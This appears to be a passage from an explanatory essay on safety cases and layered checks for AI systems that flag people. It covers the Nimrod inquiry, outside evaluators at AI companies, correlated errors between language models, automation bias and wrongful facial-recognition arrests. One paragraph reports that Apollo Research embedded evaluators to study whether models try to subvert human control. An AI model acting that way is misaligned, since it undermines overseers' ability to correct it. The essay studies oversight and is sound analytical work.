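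UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, instead calls for a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence. It lists the topics the case must address but lets the manufacturer choose the methods. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its own approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023). Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", so someone still has to decide what level of risk is reasonable.

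England's health service has two standards for clinical software that come closer to what Kenwood lacked. DCB0129 requires the provider to produce a clinical safety case with a log of hazards, and DCB0160 requires the same of the hospital or practice that deploys the software. Each must have a clinician trained in safety oversee the work. Even if the provider shows that its product works as designed, the deployer must still argue separately that its own staff and procedures make the product safe to use.

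General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are harder to fit into this format because they have no single stated use. Much of the work on them therefore starts from the worst outcomes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews proposals for "affirmative safety", under which a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance, as in nuclear regulation.

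Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes arguments of roughly this kind in its risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot version in October 2025, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion, then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. A safety case is supposed to be tested this way, with an outside reader checking the reasoning instead of just accepting the conclusion.

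However, these reports can't replace a safety case about harm to individuals. A model can pose little risk of catastrophe and still produce false positives that get people detained. A police force or benefits agency that builds a flagging system on such a model still has to make a safety case for its own use.

### Nimrod and the problem of paper safety

The strongest evidence against safety cases comes from a military aircraft that did not use AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to its safety case, completed the year before, the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly.

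The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated writing the case as paperwork.

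Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described the failings again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the planes at their base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. When the manufacturer handed it over in a PowerPoint session, about 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

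He objects more broadly that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling. The people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe, usually for a customer who wants to hear it, and they stop looking for reasons why it might not be. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, where one witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also warned of Goal Structuring Notation charts several yards long, which are so complex that they give false comfort.

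A school district could easily repeat this. Suppose it has already bought the cameras, announced them to parents and asked the provider to supply the safety case. Everyone involved then has a reason to want the safety case to support switching the system on. The principals and dispatchers who could describe the weak points may never see it.

The Nimrod Review recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records its conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, write them in-house instead of buying them in, and give front-line staff a major role. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new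 approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

### Making the argument harder to fake

One remedy is to require whoever writes a case to record counter-evidence. They would have to list the reasons why each claim might be false, what they did to find out, and which doubts remain. Safety engineers at the University of York similarly suggested to the Nimrod inquiry that people writing a case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is necessary. At Kenwood, the missing attendance logs for the administrators' training would have belonged in such a record.

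If nobody has the authority to delay the launch over an unresolved doubt, a duty to record doubts only serves to show later that the organisation knew about them.

Another remedy is to keep testing the claims after launch. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation to check particular claims. For the gun detector, an obvious one is the number of times police respond to an alert that staff have cancelled, which should be zero if the case is right. A single such response, even one that harmed nobody, would mean part of the argument was wrong, and the district should correct that part before relying on it again.

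These remedies are plausible, but there is no good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the question inconclusive and cites two reasons from the safety researchers Sujan and Habli. Statistically meaningful data on the effects of safety cases is hard to obtain, and the way organisations produce safety cases varies widely between industries.

Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose an industry averages two major accidents a decade, introduces safety cases, and has only one in the next decade. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a decade with one accident or none would occur about 41% of the time. Industries also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new regulators, equipment and training, so even a clear fall in accidents would have several possible causes.

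It would be easier to test whether safety cases work on systems that flag people than on aircraft, because false positives are much more common than air crashes. A state could require safety cases in some districts a year before others and compare how often police respond to cancelled or mistaken alerts. Until somebody does that, the argument for safety cases rests mainly on the reasoning behind them and on inquiries like Haddon-Cave's. Such inquiries can show that a hazard could have been found, but not how often safety cases find one.

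### Who checks the argument?

The usual remedy for self-serving safety cases is an independent assessor. The Nimrod's independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and the inquiry found that it shared responsibility for the failure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An assessor's value as a check depends less on being called independent than on who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessor can see, and who decides what the public gets to read.

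AI companies began testing these conditions in practice in late 2026, when they brought outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and set an independence standard that rules out owning shares in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

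The terms for outside evaluators differ a good deal, even within one company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, including the narrower ones for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
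|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | One chapter of a risk report | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Publication | No approval needed; METR can publicly question redactions | Only with the company's approval | Two reports; the company can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

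Critics have focused on OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to staff the company has approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that outsiders discover their blind spots by interviewing employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

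An assessor who can interview only approved staff could miss the people who know how the system works in practice, just as the Nimrod's safety case left out the people who knew how the aircraft was really flown and maintained. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

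METR's work at Anthropic produced the first substantial result, although that work began under an earlier arrangement. METR published two documents after spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

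Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so METR was clearly able to publish findings that its host might have preferred to avoid. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

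Companies can also influence evaluators in subtler ways than a veto. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it assesses give it access to models and let it use them for free. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its process and some of its judgements. When it evaluated an OpenAI model in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Companies also choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that causes too much trouble.

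An assessor of a school gun detector would face fewer of these difficulties. The number of alerts that staff cancelled, and the number that reached the police anyway, would not help a competitor build a better detector. State law might keep figures for single schools secret, but district totals would reveal little about any one building. Deciding who appoints the assessor is harder. An assessor appointed by the district or Omnilert would have the same reason to be agreeable as METR has. A state agency that had not bought the cameras could appoint and pay the assessor instead.

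## When does a second check remove errors?

Deployers often respond to false positives by adding another check, such as a reviewer or more software. How much this helps depends on how often the new check errs on the same cases as the first. A less accurate check can remove more errors than a more accurate one if it repeats fewer of the first check's mistakes.

### When failure rates multiply

In the million-check example, the software raises 1,000 false flags a day. Suppose a reviewer checks each one and wrongly confirms 5%, which leaves 50 wrongful actions a day. If a second reviewer checks those 50 and also wrongly confirms 5%, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 2.5 a day get through, or 0.25% (5% × 5%) of the original 1,000.

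Multiplication works only if the failures are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If a blurred picture misled the first reviewer, it will probably mislead the next one too, and most of the 50 may remain. Engineers call a single cause that defeats several safeguards a *common-cause failure*. At Kenwood, the same image misled both the software and Omnilert's monitoring team, though not the district's staff.

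The reviewer's error rate also has to be measured on images the software has flagged, because the only harmless objects a reviewer of flags sees are those that fooled the software. Someone who mistakes 5% of ordinary harmless objects for guns may do much worse on these.

### Putting numbers on dependence

The nuclear industry has used formulas for this problem since 1983, when Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* defined five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. The formulas estimate how likely an action is to fail if the action before it has failed. Applying them to a person reviewing a machine's output goes beyond their original purpose, but the reasoning is the same, since the reviewer may repeat a mistake the machine has already made. Below, *N* is the reviewer's unaided error rate of 5%.

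| Dependence | Formula | Chance of confirming a false flag | Wrongful actions per 1,000 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 5% | 50 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 9.75% | 98 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 18.6% | 186 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 52.5% | 525 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that THERP's five dependency equations are versions of one formula, *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*. Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which can be treated as the share of flags on which the reviewer follows the machine, and *N* is the reviewer's error rate on the rest. At low dependence, *a* is 1 in 20, so the reviewer follows the machine on 50 of 1,000 false flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the other 950.

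When dependence is high, a more skilful reviewer may not help much. Halving the reviewer's own error rate from 5% to 2.5% reduces wrongful actions only from 525 to about 513, whereas reducing the original reviewer's dependence from high to low prevents more than 400.

The levels are rough guesses. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to test them with student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated dependence at 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's 14% for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on only 12 to 16 trials, and every pair had at least one trial in which both actions failed, so the sample may exaggerate dependence.

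The basic error rates are uncertain as well. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, say that data are scarce and that most of the handbook's estimates come from similar work outside nuclear plants. In their worked example, moderately high stress doubles the error rate for simple steps and multiplies it by five for tasks such as monitoring a changing situation. A reviewer with two minutes to rule out a gun may therefore do worse than in a quiet test.

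### What process plants count as a safeguard

Chemical plants and refineries often use a method called layer of protection analysis. Analysts estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing. Because the method multiplies these chances, a safeguard counts only if it qualifies as an *independent protection layer*.

The most important requirements for flags are independence, specificity and auditability. A safeguard is independent if neither the original fault nor the failure of another safeguard can disable it. It is specific, according to *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, if it can detect and stop the particular event in question. It is auditable, according to the consultancy Primatech, if someone can periodically check that it works and fails no more often than the analysts assumed. The Process Improvement Institute (2011),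 another consultancy, adds that a safeguard must be fast and strong enough for the job.

Analysts applying these rules rarely give people much credit for reducing risk. HSE guidance says that analysts typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Assuming a lower failure rate requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with continued monitoring. The Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies give human layers no credit, partly because error rates are hard to measure on site. In the example, even a fully independent reviewer who failed one time in ten would leave 100 wrongful actions a day.

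According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, analysts can credit a plant's ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and a spare controller on standby does not count as redundancy. A spare can take over when the hardware breaks, but if it runs the same program, it will repeat any mistake in that program. Similarly, running a face-matching program twice on the same photograph will repeat any mistake in the program.

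Analysts can still disagree about what deserves credit. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, HSE asked 15 similar sites to carry out the analysis. The results were inconsistent enough to worry HSE, according to a conference summary from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2009).

The requirements are easier to apply to a reviewer of flags once it is clear what the reviewer sees.

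| Requirement | Reviewer who sees the machine's score first | Reviewer who sees only the raw image |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Poor, because a high score can sway the reviewer towards the machine's mistake | Better, but bad light or an awkward angle can still mislead both |
| Specificity | At risk, because the question can drift from "Is this a gun?" to "Should I trust the software?" | Good, if the reviewer has to answer a fixed question about the image |
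| Auditability | Weak, because agreement does not reveal what the reviewer would have decided alone | Good, because supervisors can add test images with known answers and count the mistakes |

Hiding the score is not quite enough, because a reviewer can infer that the software flagged any image in a queue of alerts. A deployer can prevent that inference by mixing in images that the software did not flag. It can also show the score after the reviewer has recorded a judgement, so that the score doesn't influence the first answer.

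Neither reviewer is clearly independent in the strict sense, because both rely on the same camera. An officer who talks to the person face to face gets information the camera didn't capture, but by then the person has already faced some of the consequences of the flag.

### Is a second AI model a separate check?

A second model is cheaper than a second person and works without fatigue, but studies have found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which weakens the check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian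 Law?* (2026) found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84% on those questions, below the 91% of the best single model, even though for 98% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of effective votes is:

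*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

People disagree about sentences like these, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli again found that the models' combined votes were worth only about two independent votes on a task with fixed answers. Choosing models from different developers made little difference, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. By a rougher estimate, human panels were worth four to six independent votes.

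Suppose that two AI reviewers in the running example each let through 5% of the false flags. Because their error rates are equal, the correlation plays the same role as the degree of dependence in the nuclear formula. At a correlation of 0.39, the second reviewer would confirm about 42% of the 50 flags that the first wrongly confirmed. That leaves 21 wrongful actions a day, fewer than the 50 with one reviewer but more than eight times the 2.5 expected if their errors were independent.

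Models' errors were also correlated in other tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations when identifying such packages. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

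Some evidence favours mixing models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in mixed committees remained different enough for voting to be useful. In a forecasting tournament, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the hardest model to replace in the best combination was Grok 4, which ranked only third in accuracy but made errors unlike those of the others. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found across 67 models that combining them rarely beat the best one, and that the gains came from models that failed on different questions. Voting also cannot correct a case that every model gets wrong.

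Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the other company's model, so the advantage may have come from that model being a better reviewer, not from combining different models.

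Asking a model to check its own answer is an even weaker safeguard. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models. When a model started again from the image alone, without seeing its original answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases, so hiding the first answer does not guarantee an independent judgement.

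These studies mostly cover text and older or smaller models, so a deployer should not copy their percentages into a safety case for a gun detector. The deployer can instead measure the relevant figure by collecting confirmed false flags from the first system and counting how many the second system or a human reviewer accepts.

### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening has used a second check for years, and it is one of the few areas where a large randomised trial has tested replacing part of that check with AI. In Germany, for example, two radiologists independently read each set of breast X-rays, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Double reading is meant to catch cancers that one reader would miss, without recalling too many healthy women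 for further tests.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists could see the software's output, so their readings were not independent of it.

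*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the earlier analyses, which are the source of the detection and workload figures.

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
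| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the number of interval cancers by more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not prove a reduction. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many diagnosed cancers would never have caused harm.

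MASAI is strong evidence that a dependent check can be useful if someone tests the whole arrangement. The trial cannot separate the effect of assigning two readers to high-scoring examinations from the effect of showing radiologists what the software found. AI support did not reduce false positives. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 of every 1,000 healthy women were recalled. Those women have further tests before any surgery, which gives doctors another chance to correct the mistake.

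Other screening programmes have tried to keep the software independent. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, and the software acted as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

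Radiologists and software may miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version of one program gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers were probably too small to see at screening, or not there at all, so the gap overstates how often software and radiologists miss the same visible cancers.

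### What an extra check costs

A reviewer who can cancel a false flag can also cancel a correct one. In the million-check example, nine of the 1,009 daily flags are correct. Suppose each reviewer cancels 10% of the correct flags and confirms 5% of the false ones.

| Rule for acting on a flag | Wrongful actions a day | True cases acted on, out of 10 | Share of actions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
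| No review | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| One reviewer confirms | 50 | 8.1 | 14% |
| Both of two independent reviewers confirm | 2.5 | 7.3 | 74% |
| Both confirm, with errors correlated at 0.39 | 21 | 7.6 | 27% |
| Either of two independent reviewers confirms | 98 | 8.9 | 8% |

Requiring a second independent confirmation prevents 47.5 wrongful actions a day but loses 0.8 true cases, a ratio of about 59 to one. The rule is worthwhile unless missing a true case is more than about 59 times as bad as a wrongful action. It easily meets that test for suspected benefit overpayments, where a miss costs money and a mistake may leave someone unable to pay rent. It may not meet it for a suspected gun in a school, where a deployer might prefer to act when either reviewer confirms and choose a milder first response.

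When errors are correlated, the second reviewer removes fewer flags, both false and correct. With a correlation of 0.39, both reductions are in the same proportion, but the deployer still pays for every review.

The balance also depends on how many of the flags were correct before the second check. Jin and colleagues tried a stricter check, in which the model had to look for one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. The check rejected 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would remove about 239 false flags a day in the million-check example and lose one correct flag. In London's live facial recognition, where only about ten of roughly 2,000 alerts in a year were false, it would remove two false alerts and discard about 240 correct ones.

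## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Whether a second check is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer accepts a wrong flag. In experiments, teachers, radiologists and online workers accepted many errors they could have caught and rejected some correct outputs. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, explains only some of these mistakes.

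### The same wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

Researchers can isolate automation bias by giving people the same wrong answer and changing only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the score, others that an AI system had. About half of the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed score was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the score was too lenient.

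The label made a significant difference only when the score was too harsh, not when it was too lenient. For harsh scores, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the score, and 1.58 points away if they believed an AI had. The difference is about 14% before adjusting for differences between the teachers, and 22% after.

The wrong score itself caused more error than the AI label did. A teacher who left the harsh score of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, and teachers removed only a little over half of that error even when they thought the score came from a colleague. They could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers. They did worse with lenient scores, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points off whether the score was attributed to AI or to a colleague.

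The harsh scores are more like false positives, because both hurt the person being judged. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, is that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. If that also applies to flags, reviewers may trust the AI too much when a mistake would hurt someone. But one survey exercise, with no real grades at stake, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

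### Errors that take knowledge to see

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could see which kinds people noticed.

Beck and colleagues found that participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. Participants could confirm one correct figure only if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

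Automation bias cannot explain that last result, because it would have led people to accept the figure. The participants probably didn't understand the rule well enough to check the answer, so they made mistakes in both directions. Reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge can both accept wrong outputs (*over-reliance*) and reject correct ones (*under-reliance*).

Participants who were sceptical of AI did better overall. They accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so suspicion helped. If only one figure in a hundred had been wrong, the same suspicion might have caused more errors than it prevented.

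### Bias that no single case reveals

Some faults are almost impossible to see in a single case, however much the reviewer knows. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 online participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes per shortlist, and in most rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

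For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the participants' choices followed the recommendations closely.

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
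| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The often-quoted figure of 90% therefore comes from the most extreme bias. The results for moderate bias are more worrying for a deployer, because Wilson and colleagues based the moderately biased recommendations on the measured behaviour of real models, and participants reproduced that bias almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them.

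All four serious candidates were equally good, so no individual shortlist was wrong. As with false alerts, someone would have to compare groups over many cases to detect the bias.

### Experts who gave the machine too little weight

Radiologists in another large experiment would have done better, on average, if they had given more weight to the AI's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

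Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula for how people combine two sources of evidence:

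log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(odds before)

*L* is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is larger than *d*, the person gives the AI too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues use the term *automation neglect* for giving the AI too little weight, which is when *b* is smaller than *d*.

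Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's output looks six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the radiologist gives the output full weight, the odds become 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. At half weight (*b* = 0.5), the chance rises only to 38%. But the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. If the AI's output mostly reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it may only double the odds, and the right answer is then 33%.

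The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as if it came from a separate source, so they counted some of its evidence twice.

Other experiments have looked for automation bias and found none. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The third group were civil servants. They took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used on childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

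Together, these experiments do not support a general rule that people trust machines too much, so a deployer has to measure both how often its reviewers accept wrong flags and how often they cancel correct ones.

### Why rare mistakes are the hardest to see

Most of these experiments gave reviewers many errors to find, and reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best evidence for this comes from tasks without AI. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

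Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same X-rays in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

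People who seldom find what they are looking for become less ready to report it. People also miss more during long shifts. In experiments by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, people watched a pointer on a clock face for two hours, looking for an occasional double jump, and their detection rate fell within the first half-hour.

What is rare among the flags a reviewer checks depends on the system. The table applies the 7% and 30% figures from the luggage experiment to two examples from earlier sections. The results are only illustrative, because checking a flag differs from searching a picture.

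| | Nearly all flags right | Nearly all flags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Example | London's live facial recognition: about 10 of 2,000 alerts a year were false | The million-check example: 9 of 1,009 flags a day are correct |
| What the reviewer has to notice | A false flag | A correct flag |
| Habit the work encourages | Confirming | Cancelling |
| Overlooked at a miss rate of 7% | 0.7 false flags a year | 0.6 true cases a day |
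| Overlooked at a miss rate of 30% | 3 false flags a year | 2.7 true cases a day |

School gun detection resembles the right-hand column, since reviewers dismiss about 96% of Omnilert's alerts. At Kenwood, the habit of cancelling alerts favoured the right decision, although the reviewers' cancellation went unheeded. The same habit would have made it harder for them to judge a real gun correctly.

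Reviewers can overlook a larger share of false flags when the software makes fewer of them. If half of 1,000 flags are false and the reviewer overlooks 7% of those, 35 people face a wrongful action. If the software improves until only ten flags are false but the reviewer now overlooks 30% of them, three people face one. The improvement is still well worth having. But a deployer that measured the reviewer in a trial full of errors would apply the 7% rate and expect 0.7 wrongful actions instead of three, so its safety case would understate them by a factor of about four.

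### Arrests after false face matches

Reviewers in experiments usually have the evidence they need in front of them, while police officers with a facial recognition match have to look for it. In the best-known wrongful arrests, officers often didn't look for that evidence.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches. According to Lazzaro's *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (2025), the newspaper found that police had failed to check alibis in six cases and to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.

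The Washington Post found usable records at 23 police departments. Fifteen of them had used facial recognition matches to arrest people without any independent evidence, in most cases despite internal policies requiring officers to corroborate every match.

In the case of Christopher Gatlin, in St. Louis, several required checks failed in turn. Local policy barred using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for any decision, and the program's manual called for a high-quality picture, but detectives searched with a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. They then showed Gatlin's photograph to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. A third officer was supposed to run the photo line-up impartially, but a detective steered the victim after he pointed to someone else. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped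 the charges. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

In other cases it is less clear that anyone broke a rule. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, as a bank fraud suspect with the help of facial recognition. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months* reports that bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), she spent nearly six months in jail, almost four of them in Tennessee before her transfer. The interim police chief told the television network A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete". The department adopted a formal facial recognition policy only afterwards.

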